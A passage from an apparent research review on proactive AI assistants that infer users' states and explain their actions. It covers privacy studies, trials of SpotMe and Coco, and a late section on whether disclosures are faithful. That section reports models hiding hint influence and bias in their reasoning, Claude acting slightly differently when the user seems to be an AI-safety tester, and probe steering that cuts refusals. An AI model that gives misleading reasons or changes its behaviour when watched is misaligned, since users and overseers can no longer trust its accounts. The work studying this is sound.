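| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools, to take actions | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the platform. People reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and were getting something in return, which wasn't true of the others. The ratings fit this explanation, because when participants thought it valuable for the system to know something, they were more comfortable with the platform using it but no more comfortable with advertisers doing so.

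The figure for third-party tools matters most for proactive assistants, but it is the least reliable. About half the participants found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and participants rated the two identically for 137 of the 215 inferences. Those who saw a difference wanted to approve each action, at least at first. Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so the results don't separate objections to the company from objections to what it would do. An assistant that takes actions but belongs to a platform people already use could score closer to either 3.75 or 2.34.

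One participant also distinguished visible recommendations from changes in how the system talks to its user, and thought the latter were "when it gets creepy". On this view, a chatbot that quietly becomes gentler because it has inferred that someone is sad may disturb them more than one that openly suggests a walk. That is a reason to disclose inferences that affect only an assistant's tone, which are the easiest to leave unmentioned.

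People can also see the same recipient differently. Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed thought of the assistant as a helper that doesn't judge, and found it easier to confide in than a person. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and told it less. Their paper cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the AI neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

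However, Taheri and colleagues also cite a study by Tran and others in which 300 ChatGPT users judged hypothetical cases of information being shared. Safeguards such as anonymity affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. A disclosure that states an inference but not who can see it therefore leaves out much of what people use to decide whether they mind.

### Inferences from people's phones

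In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group, 465 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They built a phone app, PRIVA-SEE, to imitate what advertising companies could do with a language model. Participants let the app read at least some of their contacts, calendar, location and photos. It uploaded only ten photos per person, but picked ones likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret".

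One model examined the photos, and another examined everything else. A further step selected the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The app showed these one at a time. Participants rated how accurate, comfortable and surprising each was, then saw the model's reasoning. Before and after using the app, they rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to the same kinds of data.

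Participants called 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The system ran on Llama models from 2024 and had about three minutes per person, so a company with current models could probably do better. But nearly a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", which makes them easier to get right. Some were hardly inferences. For example, the app told one person that they had a tattoo on their left shoulder, which it had detected in a photo.

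Very few of the inferences were about anyone's state of mind. Only 2.6% were about mental health, compared with a quarter about location and 17% about finances, and several of the mental health inferences only restated therapy appointments from a calendar. People's reactions to being told "You live in a suburb" are therefore weak evidence of how they would react to "You are exhausted".

Some inferences were correct but rested on poor reasoning. The system told one participant that they belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in their area did. For a similar reason, it told another that they were probably Hispanic. Both agreed with the conclusion. If an assistant showed only the conclusion, users could not object to being judged on the basis of who lives near them.

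Like the ChatGPT users, these participants were more comfortable with accurate inferences. They were somewhat or extremely comfortable with 66% of the accurate ones but 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak, at 0.263 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Discomfort may also partly explain the low accuracy ratings, because people who dislike a conclusion about themselves have a reason to call it wrong.

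The link is weak partly because people judge accurate inferences by their content. In 65.3% of the comments explaining discomfort with an accurate inference, people said the inference was sensitive or private. People also reacted differently to inaccurate inferences. One person whose income the system had overestimated feared that a burglar or the tax authorities might make the same mistake. Another was pleased, saying, "I would like to have high income and have people think that." This suggests that some users won't correct a mistake that flatters them.

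### A fall in willingness to share

After using PRIVA-SEE, people were less comfortable giving a social media app their data. For someone who gave the inferences average ratings, the odds of choosing a more comfortable answer fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for calendars and 52% for location. For contacts, they fell by about 40%, but the published margin of error is implausibly small, which suggests a calculation error. Answering a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would now be more comfortable sharing.

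Willingness fell most among people who were uncomfortable with the inferences drawn about them. For photos, the odds of being willing fell by about 83% among people one standard deviation less comfortable than average, compared with 39% among those one standard deviation more comfortable. Radway and colleagues also say that the fall was largest when people also found the inferences accurate, but their figures don't establish this. In the three models with believable margins of error, the estimated effect of accuracy on the change was small enough to be due to chance.

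The study also had no control group, which is a larger problem. Participants read repeated warnings about sensitive data, spent about half an hour thinking about privacy, and then answered the same questions again. Some might have become more cautious even without seeing any inferences. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. The researchers did not check whether participants later changed their phone settings.

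If the effect is real, a company that wants data would see it as a failure, because disclosure frightened customers away. But sharing less with a social media company was a sensible response for participants who had learned that ten photos and a calendar could reveal a medical condition. The loss would be more serious if people became equally reluctant to share data with an assistant that used it well on their behalf.

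### Curiosity in one study and caution in the other

The two studies' ratings of individual inferences are closer than their apparent disagreement suggests. One study mostly found curiosity, while the other found that people became more guarded.

| | Reflective Layer | PRIVA-SEE |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 regular ChatGPT users | 465 smartphone owners |
| Data | Messages they had typed to ChatGPT | Contacts, calendar, location and photos |
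| Selection of inferences | Half by participants, half by the system for sensitivity | By the system for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy |
| At least somewhat accurate | 77% | 65.5% |
| Average comfort per inference (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.46 |
| Recipient in later questions | The AI platform, advertisers and third-party tools | A social media app |

Comfort was above the midpoint of the scale in both studies. The wording differed, so the half-point gap is only approximate, and the lower accuracy in PRIVA-SEE may explain some of it. The main difference is that Monteiro and colleagues next asked how people felt about what they had seen, and people mostly said they were interested, while Radway and colleagues asked whether people would give their data to a social media company. When the ChatGPT users considered advertisers, their comfort also fell well below the midpoint, so people can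 enjoy reading an inference about themselves and still not want a social media company or advertiser to have it.

The source of the data probably mattered too. People knew ChatGPT would read the messages they wrote to it, but they hadn't saved their friends as contacts to tell an app about their religion. An assistant with access to a phone combines the two situations, because its user has chosen to talk to it but may have forgotten what else it can see.

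The samples and the framing pushed the results in the same direction. The ChatGPT users were already comfortable with AI, rating their familiarity with it at 4.3 out of 5, and 15 of them used language models every day. They explored at their own pace and chose half of the inferences they rated. Participants in the larger study downloaded an app that was presented as a demonstration of privacy risks and that determined what they saw. About half of the eligible people Radway and colleagues recruited dropped out before taking part, so the most cautious may be missing from that study too.

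Neither study shows how people would react to an assistant that discloses inferences as it works. Both groups saw inferences that researchers had generated, not the ones that ChatGPT or an advertiser actually held about them. No meeting was moved or phone silenced because of a wrong inference, so participants were free to be curious. People might be more bothered by a mistake that wasted their afternoon, and they might forgive an intrusive inference more easily if it led to a helpful action. SpotMe is a closer test because it acted on what it inferred.

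Participants also saw their inferences only once, and novelty may account for much of their interest. The advertising study offers limited evidence about the effect of repetition. One man's curiosity turned to irritation after he saw the same advertisement repeatedly, and others stopped noticing it. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues had told an assistant about the caregivers who prepare things for them each morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. The user has given up correcting it and scrolls past the reminder. If an assistant explained every morning that it had muted a user's phone because they seemed tired, the user might also start skipping the explanation, and would then miss it on the day it was wrong.

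## Trials of proactive assistants that explain why they stepped in

People may find a wrong inference about themselves less amusing when an assistant has acted on it than when they read it in a list. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, gave people such an assistant, SpotMe, which watches a user's screen, listens to them think aloud, tracks their clicks and decides for itself when to help.

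### How SpotMe decides

The project began with a researcher pretending to be the assistant, as the experts had done for Lumière. Fourteen people explored a website of charts about fatal police use of force in the United States while the researcher watched their screens and sent advice by chat. The researcher stepped in unasked 70 times, and participants took up the help in 38 of those cases. When they didn't, the advice had often come at a bad moment, or the researcher should have asked first. Participants also wanted to know what had prompted the advice. One couldn't tell whether the assistant had reacted to their voice, their cursor or both.

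SpotMe automates the researcher's job. Every 15 seconds, it sends a language model ten screenshots, a log of clicks and a transcript of what the user said, all from the last half-minute. The model describes what the user seems to be doing and whether it could help. It then weighs how good its evidence is, what help would add, what might go wrong if it stays silent, and how much harm stepping in would do if it has misread the situation. Gumbo weighs similar factors with a formula instead.

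SpotMe stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps at once. If a user reads aloud that 70% of the incidents involved Black people, but the chart shows 35%, SpotMe should correct the user without asking.

An audit panel lists these decisions. Each entry shows what SpotMe detected from each source, what it inferred was happening, what help it considered, and why it acted or held back. The panel includes decisions to stay silent, which assistants rarely disclose. A full list would be unreadable at four decisions a minute, so SpotMe leaves out repeated entries when the situation hasn't changed. Such a list could show the woman with the muted phone what the assistant inferred about her but did not act on, which no explanation of an action can show.

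### Understanding a decision without accepting it

Sixteen people then used SpotMe on the same website in sessions of about 90 minutes. They tried it, studied the audit, and then changed the settings. Afterwards they rated statements about SpotMe from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| What participants rated | Average |
|---|---|
| The explanation helped them understand why SpotMe intervened | 6.50 |
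| Seeing decisions to stay silent helped them understand how it decided | 6.44 |
| The information was easy to make sense of | 6.13 |
| The help matched what they were trying to do | 5.69 |
| SpotMe intervened at appropriate moments | 5.63 |

These ratings are high, but they measure how well participants felt they understood. A researcher had just introduced them to the audit, and the team had recruited some of them through its own networks. Khan and colleagues describe the audit as an account written for users rather than a trace of the model's reasoning, so an entry could be clear and still misrepresent that reasoning.

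Three participants had taken the assistant's silences for lag or thought it was waiting for a question. After reading the audit's entries about silence, they described it as having decided not to speak. Their first impression may have been partly right, though, because some of the silence was delay. SpotMe took about 13 seconds to reach each decision.

A good explanation should let users understand a decision and still reject it, or part of the reasoning behind it, as five participants did. One understood that SpotMe had stayed quiet because they had found what they were looking for, but would have liked it to confirm that they were in the right place. Another agreed that SpotMe should have pointed out their misuse of the word "rate" but disputed part of its justification.

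Disagreeing with an entry did not change what SpotMe did next. One participant wanted to tell it, "Don't stay silent next time." Another noticed that SpotMe seemed to hold back because of a negative comment they had made earlier, and they didn't want a passing reaction to become a rule. An assistant could satisfy both by asking whether an objection applies to this occasion or to all similar ones.

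### From a cursor to "confused"

Five of the 16 participants could see what SpotMe had sensed but not how it had reached a conclusion about them. One read an entry that treated their behaviour as a sign of possible confusion and asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" They wondered whether it had timed their clicks or tracked how calmly they moved the cursor. Another said the record of mouse and keyboard activity showed only "the actions", but they wanted to know how SpotMe interpreted those actions.

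The entries disclosed the evidence, the inferred state and the action, but these users could not see why the evidence pointed to that state. When SpotMe corrects a misread chart, the user can immediately see why, because they said 70% and the chart shows 35%. A slow cursor is more ambiguous, because the user could be confused or just reading carefully. Explanations are therefore likely to be weakest for inferences about mental states.

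### What people let it sense and do

At the end of the session, participants chose the settings they imagined wanting on their own computers.

| The most that SpotMe may do | Participants |
|---|---|
| Help without asking | 7 |
| Ask before helping | 4 |
| Stay silent until the user asks | 2 |
| It depends on the situation | 3 |

SpotMe was set to help without asking at the start of every session, so some of the seven may simply have kept the default. But the reasons people gave sound considered. One thought it would be tedious to answer a question every time, when they could just ignore help they didn't need. Those who preferred to be asked mostly wanted to finish their own thought first. The kind of help also mattered. One participant switched off help with interpreting the charts because it felt "kind of risky" to have an AI tell them what to think about the patterns.

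People can evidently want fewer interruptions without wanting to be watched less. Nine people let SpotMe keep using the screen, their speech and their clicks, but four of them did not let it help without asking. One wanted it to keep observing silently so that it would already understand the problem when they asked for help.

That makes a record of silent decisions more valuable, because users otherwise can't tell that an assistant is still drawing inferences when it says nothing. One participant chose "ask first" partly because they could check later what SpotMe had considered. But everyone studied the audit before choosing settings, so the trial can't show that the audit affected their choices.

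### Clicking for the assistant's benefit

Once they knew which signals SpotMe used, some participants began to produce them deliberately. One highlighted text "on purpose", explaining, "I know it looks for my clicks." Another started asking leading questions because SpotMe seemed to respond to questions. Three more expected to have to make similar efforts if they turned off one of its sources. One said that with the microphone off, they would need to click and scroll more deliberately, and they found the thought tiring.

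These people wanted SpotMe to reach true conclusions, so they weren't gaming it. But someone who highlights a sentence to inform an assistant has a little less attention left for the sentence. Their highlights also start to show what they think the assistant should notice, rather than what caught their eye. A system that doesn't account for this change could draw worse inferences the harder its users try to help.

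Only two people changed their behaviour during the session, and everyone was thinking aloud to a system that listened. People working quietly at their own desks might never do so.

### An agent that gives its reasons to other people

*Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent* (Jain, Farzan and Lee, 2023) describes an agent that explains itself to the user's friends, family and colleagues, whereas SpotMe explained itself only to its user. The agent learns from phone use, sensors and the calendar when the user is likely to leave a message unread. It then tells the sender that the user may be unavailable, often with a reason, such as a calendar event or the phone being in a bag.

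The team had first tried the agent on 12 people for two weeks in late 2020. It spent the first week learning their habits and sent 310 replies in the second. The designers had deliberately stopped it from naming what its owner was doing, so it could report that a room was dark and quiet but not conclude that the owner was asleep.

The people who received these reports drew conclusions anyway. One participant was in bed when the agent told her father she was somewhere noisy, probably because it had picked up the air conditioning. She worried he would think she was at a party. Another participant's contacts found the remarks about light and silence creepy.

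The agent was meant to free people from their phones, but the results were mixed. Participants took an average of 23 minutes to look at new messages in the second week, up from 18 in the first. Half said they used their phones less, and half said they used them more. Some kept checking their phones to stop the agent from replying, because they had guessed that an idle phone would trigger it. The trial had no comparison group, so the five-minute increase could have had other causes.

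Participants noticed the agent's unwanted replies far more than its missing ones. All 12 reported unwanted replies and only four reported missing ones, even though the agent wrongly replied on only 3% of the occasions when they were available and failed to reply on 55% of those when they weren't. People who rely on their own observations will therefore underestimate how often an assistant fails to act compared with how often it acts wrongly. A record of when it didn't act could correct this.

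### Wanting reasons and wanting control

For the later study, 14 new people used the agent for two weeks and then met online in pairs to sketch the explanations they would have liked. Nobody had told them how the agent made its predictions, and many of their guesses were wrong. One person thought it read their messages, and another suspected that it used the camera. Wrong guesses led to pointless requests. For example, a participant who believed that the agent considered the content of messages wanted a way to overrule it on that point.

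Like SpotMe's users, these participants could see the evidence but not why it mattered. One understood what the replies said about them, "but not why it chose to send it because of that". This gap is easier to excuse here because the agent looks for signals that tend to accompany unread messages, such as a dim room, and these need not be the reason the messages go unread.

Participants also wanted the agent to explain why it had not acted. One had told the agent where they worked and expected it to send replies during working hours. When it sent none, they wondered why the app had asked for their location, which seemed "kind of shady". A sentence explaining why the agent had not replied might have resolved this suspicion.

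Explanations alone were not enough. "I could know 'why' all day," said one participant, who wanted to know how to make the agent stop. Five of the seven pairs went from asking for a reason to asking for a way to teach the agent. They sketched explanations with controls, such as a thumbs-down that would let the user say what the reply should have been. One pair wanted the agent to share a detail only when it was 90% confident.

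Jain and colleagues had asked these people to design explanations, so it is unsurprising that they wanted some. Their sketches are better evidence of what an explanation should contain than of how many users would read it, and the study did not test the designs on a working phone.

### Help that nobody asked for

Users may resent an assistant's unrequested help whatever reason it gives for stepping in. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether such help makes people feel less competent. They measured this "self-threat", a threat to someone's positive view of themselves, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

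In both experiments, full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation. In the first, they either asked for help or received an unprompted offer, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In the second, an AI built into PowerPoint either responded to a request, offered help and waited for an answer, or produced a draft without being asked.

| Experiment | What happened | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
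|---|---|---|---|
| 761 people | They asked a colleague | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| | A colleague stepped in | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| | They asked ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| | ChatGPT stepped in | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 571 people | They asked the AI | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| | The AI offered and waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| | The AI produced a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In both experiments, people found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for. When an AI stepped in, self-threat rose modestly, by roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, it rose three times as much when a colleague stepped in. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, less likely to say they would use the tool again, and less convinced that it would make them productive.

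Harari and Amir conclude that threat explains the lower willingness. That is plausible, but they measured threat and willingness after the same short story, so a general dislike of the pop-up could have produced both answers.

Asking first did not help. The difference between offering to do the work and doing it unasked was small enough to be due to chance. Designers still have a good reason to ask, because it lets users veto a mistake, but asking may not protect users' pride.

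Participants in these experiments received no help, so they could not find out whether the draft was any good. Most of SpotMe's users, who did receive help, thought it well timed, though one described "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe responded while they were still forming a thought.

### Whether naming the need would make it worse

None of the imagined messages gave a reason. ChatGPT's began, "Hey, let me help you with this," so readers had to work out what it had noticed. Harari and Amir did not test whether "You seem to be stuck" would have hurt more or less, and they leave the effect of transparency to future research. The SpotMe and auto-reply studies don't answer this either, because neither compared people who received a reason with people who didn't.

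There are good arguments for and against having an assistant explain why it stepped in. Harari and Amir think unrequested help is threatening because it implies that the recipient can't cope. "You seem to be stuck" makes that explicit, and if Pinker is right about plain speech, the user can no longer pretend that nobody noticed. But a user who gets no reason has to guess one, and may choose the least flattering. An assistant that explains itself could instead blame the website, for example by saying "This filter is hard to clear."

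The effect probably depends on what the explanation mentions. SpotMe's correction about the chart gives the right figure without mentioning the reader's state of mind, whereas "You seem confused" mentions only that state. Users may find it easier to hear that they seem exhausted than that they seem confused, because three late nights suggest hard work rather than a lack of ability.

A test would need only a few more versions of the PowerPoint story. The AI's message could give no reason, what the AI had observed, the state it had inferred, or both the observation and the inference. Some of the stated reasons should be wrong, to show whether an explanation that soothes people also stops them from noticing mistakes.

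Harari and Amir suggest praising the user's work before pointing out what needs attention. This might well reduce the threat. But if the assistant praises work it has judged to be poor, it misrepresents its assessment, and the user loses the information that disclosure was supposed to provide.

### What practitioners would build

Companies that build assistants will have to settle these questions before there is experimental evidence to guide them. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, asked 26 people who work on AI products to design assistants that infer mental states. They worked in pairs of one engineer and one designer, using stories in which an AI had misread someone. In one story, a burned-out woman called Lina comes home, drops her keys and stands still by the door. Her smart home infers that she is preparing for a productive evening, so it brightens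 the lights and starts the coffee machine.

In most of the new designs, the AI would make a suggestion or ask for confirmation instead of taking an irreversible step, because its inference might be wrong. Two of the pairs who worked on Lina's story had the AI infer that she wanted to be left alone and turn itself off. This is considerate, but to her it would look exactly like a fault, and SpotMe's users showed how easily people misread a silence.

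The pairs typically used two to five kinds of data, such as facial expressions, heart rate and the state of the kitchen. Each additional kind might make the inference more accurate, but the explanation would then have to be longer or leave more out. Some practitioners doubted that people would accept so much observation, and one engineer asked, "Do the people want to be seen?"

In another story, three friends are planning a trip with an AI, and one of them, Lily, goes quiet when it proposes an itinerary. One pair's AI used her medical information to infer why she was reluctant, then suggested other plans. The designer realised that the AI could not explain the change without revealing to Lily's friends that it had inferred she was in pain, so it "would have to lie in a way in order to be transparent".

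The assistant could avoid lying by showing the inference to Lily alone before proposing anything to the group. She could then correct it and decide what her friends should hear. If the assistant changes the plan first, someone will ask why, and even "that's private" would give her away.

Wang and colleagues collected storyboards of four drawings each rather than working products. The storyboards are useful for showing what experienced people expect to go wrong, but no user has experienced the results.

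### Programming assistants and a week of ordinary use

Programmers have tried proactive assistants that show some of their workings. According to Khan and colleagues, users of one called ProAIDE found its concise rationales and previews useful. Another, Codellaborator, displayed its current activity, and users became more aware of what it was doing. Neither finding shows that people made better decisions as a result. Programmers can also check a claim that a function contains an error by looking at the function, but users have nothing similar to inspect when an assistant tells them they are confused.

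Codellaborator also adjusts how often it interrupts based on which suggestions people ignore. This means they don't need a settings page, but the system treats ignoring a suggestion as evidence of what they want.

SpotMe's participants used it once, on a researcher's computer, and had little to lose if its advice was wrong. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial closer to ordinary life, in which ten people used a desktop assistant called Coco for a week during their everyday work. Coco watched their screens, built a general user model and learned from their reactions when to offer help. The trial measured the timing of that help but did not test the effect of explaining it.

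Coco's timing improved over the week. The team scored it from 0 to 1, and a high score required that people welcome most of Coco's offers and seldom have to ask for help it hadn't offered. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten participants received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. A 90-minute session would have measured Coco near its worst, and may be equally misleading about how people respond to explanations. Every participant used the version that learned, so some of the gain could have come from people getting used to Coco.

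Coco writes what it learns as instructions, which one of the researchers examined on their own computer. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and stayed quiet when they were only scrolling. A user could read and correct rules like these far more easily than a score for confusion, and Shao and colleagues recommend that assistants in practical use let people inspect, edit and reset what the assistants have learned.

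Without such a page, users may teach an assistant things they didn't mean to. Coco counts a suggestion as unwelcome if the user dismisses it without opening it. A user who dismisses one because a colleague has just walked in would teach Coco the wrong thing, and might not know that the dismissal had taught it anything.

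## Tests of whether a disclosed inference is the one that drove the action

Editing one of Coco's rules helps a user only if Coco then acts on the new version. Similarly, a disclosure helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the inference that drove the action. Suppose an assistant offers to decline a dinner invitation for the woman in the running example and explains, "You have had six meetings today." She has had six meetings, but the assistant would have made the same offer on a day without any. It made the offer because her messages have become short and flat over the past month and its language model has inferred that she seems depressed. Like an incomplete explanation of an advertisement, the assistant's explanation is true but omits the inference that led to the offer.

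This can happen without anyone planning it. A language model that has to give a reason will write a plausible one, and a crowded calendar is a more tactful reason to skip dinner than depression. If the woman replies that she enjoys busy days, the assistant will give another reason to decline the next invitation. Because she doesn't know the assistant has inferred that she is depressed, she can't correct the inference if it's wrong or, if it's right, consider whether an evening with friends might do her good.

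An assistant can draw its disclosures from any of three sources.

| Source of the disclosure | How it can mislead the user |
|---|---|
| A written user model that the assistant consults | The assistant ignores what is written, or acts on something that isn't |
| The language model's own account of its reasons | The account omits whatever changed the answer |
| A reading of the language model's internal activity | The reading picks up information that has no effect on the answer |

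### Written user models

An assistant can store a fact and still not use it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) give the example of an assistant that notes a peanut allergy while polishing an email, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. They tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people. One test asked about the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, and a second language model judged whether the reply reflected the preference better than a reply written without memory.

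The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3%, or 54.6% with a memory program called Mem0. Preferences about health and therapy had the least effect on what systems did. A profile page that lists "allergic to pollen" may therefore describe what an assistant has stored without explaining its actions.

In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), even irrelevant stored facts about a user shifted the written reasoning of all four language models tested. As an example of what should not happen, the paper describes a model that switches from discussing legal risk in a workplace dispute to offering emotional support because the user's profile lists them as young or disabled.

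The written model may also be incomplete. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) gave five commercial assistants invented personal details and found that the memory users could see contained, on average, about 20% fewer of these details than the assistants had stored. Deleting an entry may not remove its influence. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), agents could still reproduce a private code after the user had deleted the message containing it, because stored notes derived from that message remained.

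Meta's CLEAR system shows Instagram and Facebook users a list of their inferred interests and lets them edit it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) test the list's accuracy and its influence separately. To measure accuracy, they surveyed 393 users, who endorsed about 88.5% of the interests they rated. To measure influence, they randomly assigned users to versions of the system in which they had removed, one after another, the parts that act on newly added interests. With each removal, the share of new interests that brought a matching video the same day fell by 8.7 to 13.7 percentage points.

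The experiment is good evidence that edits have an effect, but it concerned interests that people had added themselves, so it doesn't establish how much inferred interests matter. Guo and colleagues also don't claim that the list shows everything the recommender has learned about a person.

### The language model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assistant can show users this text or a summary of it. PRIVA-SEE showed its users this kind of reasoning. Researchers test such accounts by adding a piece of information to a question, checking whether it changes the answer, and then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

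*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledge hints that exert social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules, which is worrying because assistants have strong incentives to please their users.

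Unlike those hints, the details tested in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) were facts about a person. The researchers gave seven models pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one personal detail. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved it once a sentence about the applicant's religion was added. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem the first time and as outweighed by good credit the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

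In the hiring task, the largely unmentioned effects of gender and race were about 3 to 5 points. For many other combinations of model and detail, the reasoning did cite the detail.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran the same tasks in Claude Code, a programming assistant, and changed only who the user appeared to be. They used 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and invented members of the public. When the user seemed to be a prominent figure in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Claude mentioned who the user was in its reasoning in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

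This percentage may overstate the omission. It covers every trial, and the average effects were so small that the user's identity probably made no difference in most of them. The researchers could also read only summaries of these Claude models' reasoning. Their comparison of 24 models is more worrying. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though the effects on behaviour had not gone away. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

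Claude mentioned the user much more often when the researchers told it that the user worked on testing AI for misaligned behaviour than when it had to recognise the user's name. If that pattern is general, a model's account will be least complete about its inferences, which disclosure is meant to reveal.

Some researchers think these experiments are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it, for instance by skipping options that the model would otherwise have considered. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may bias the reasoning gradually. Researchers may be able to detect this by comparing the reasoning with and without the hint, but a user sees only one version. Recent models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less text to check.

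### TalkTuner

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of what it writes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the first working example, TalkTuner, which shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them while they talk to it.

TalkTuner relies on probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. As Llama 2, the language model in TalkTuner, processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of 5,120 numbers, *x*. A probe multiplies these by a list of weights, *θ*, and converts the total into a probability:

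*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. One probe might give the probability that the user is an adolescent, and another the probability that the user is an older adult. Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable real conversations, so they used language models to play users of each type. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations not used in training.

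High accuracy shows only that the information is present. To test whether it affected the chatbot's answers, Chen and colleagues shifted the chatbot's internal activity in the direction associated with, for example, a wealthy user, and compared the answer with one for a poor user. They used 30 questions for each characteristic. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status, and 100% on age and education. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it responded that there were no direct flights.

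The test has limits. The researchers chose questions whose answers could plausibly depend on the user. Altering a model's activity shows that an inference can affect a reply, but not whether it affected an ordinary one. The alterations worked best with a second set of probes, though the set trained to read the user's characteristics did almost as well, succeeding for 80% to 93% of the questions.

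Nineteen people then asked TalkTuner for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, then one with a dashboard showing the four characteristics, then one that also let them change the values and get a new answer. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

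Five participants were uncomfortable seeing these inferences, and seven worried about privacy. Yet participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7) and to control it (6.00). One said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust ..."

Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. When one man set his status to low, the chatbot shortened his Maldives trip from ten days to eight. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and was sad that the best setting didn't match her gender. Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when it was right about them, but discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust.

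The same man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had inferred that he was a woman. The inference was wrong, but the dashboard appears to have correctly reported what drove the suggestions, so he could see the error and fix it. A dashboard that displayed his true gender would have described him more accurately but would not have explained the suggestions.

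Most participants were students or researchers, and all four characteristics were outward facts. TalkTuner did not try to read anyone's mood.

### Reading what a model believes about its user

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, judge what a model believes about a user by what it does next. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is treating them as a resident of Japan. A valid reading of the model's belief has to match such behaviour, and altering what the reading measures has to change the behaviour. A probe trained to predict users' true characteristics has the wrong target, because the model may be mistaken about them.

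Researchers trained one language model, a decoder, to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On real conversations with a small Llama model, the decoder matched users' actual gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the model's behaviour 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time. With a larger Llama model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while direct questions gave the right answer at most 26% of the time.

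A version of the decoder that used only a middle layer of the network read beliefs about as well as one that used every layer. But when the researchers altered the network's activity until this decoder detected a different belief, the model's answers often didn't change to match. The controls on a dashboard built with it would therefore have little effect, even though the dashboard would look right.

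*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to a model's beliefs about its user's mental state, such as whether the user is stressed, sad or hostile. In its tests, probes trained on artificial cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama. TalkTuner's training data was role-played, so it may also work less well on natural conversations, though its results with real people were better than that.

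In one experiment, researchers altered only a model's inference about whether the user meant harm. The model's refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Altering its inference about the user's gender had much less effect. So an inference about a user's intentions can drive what a model does.

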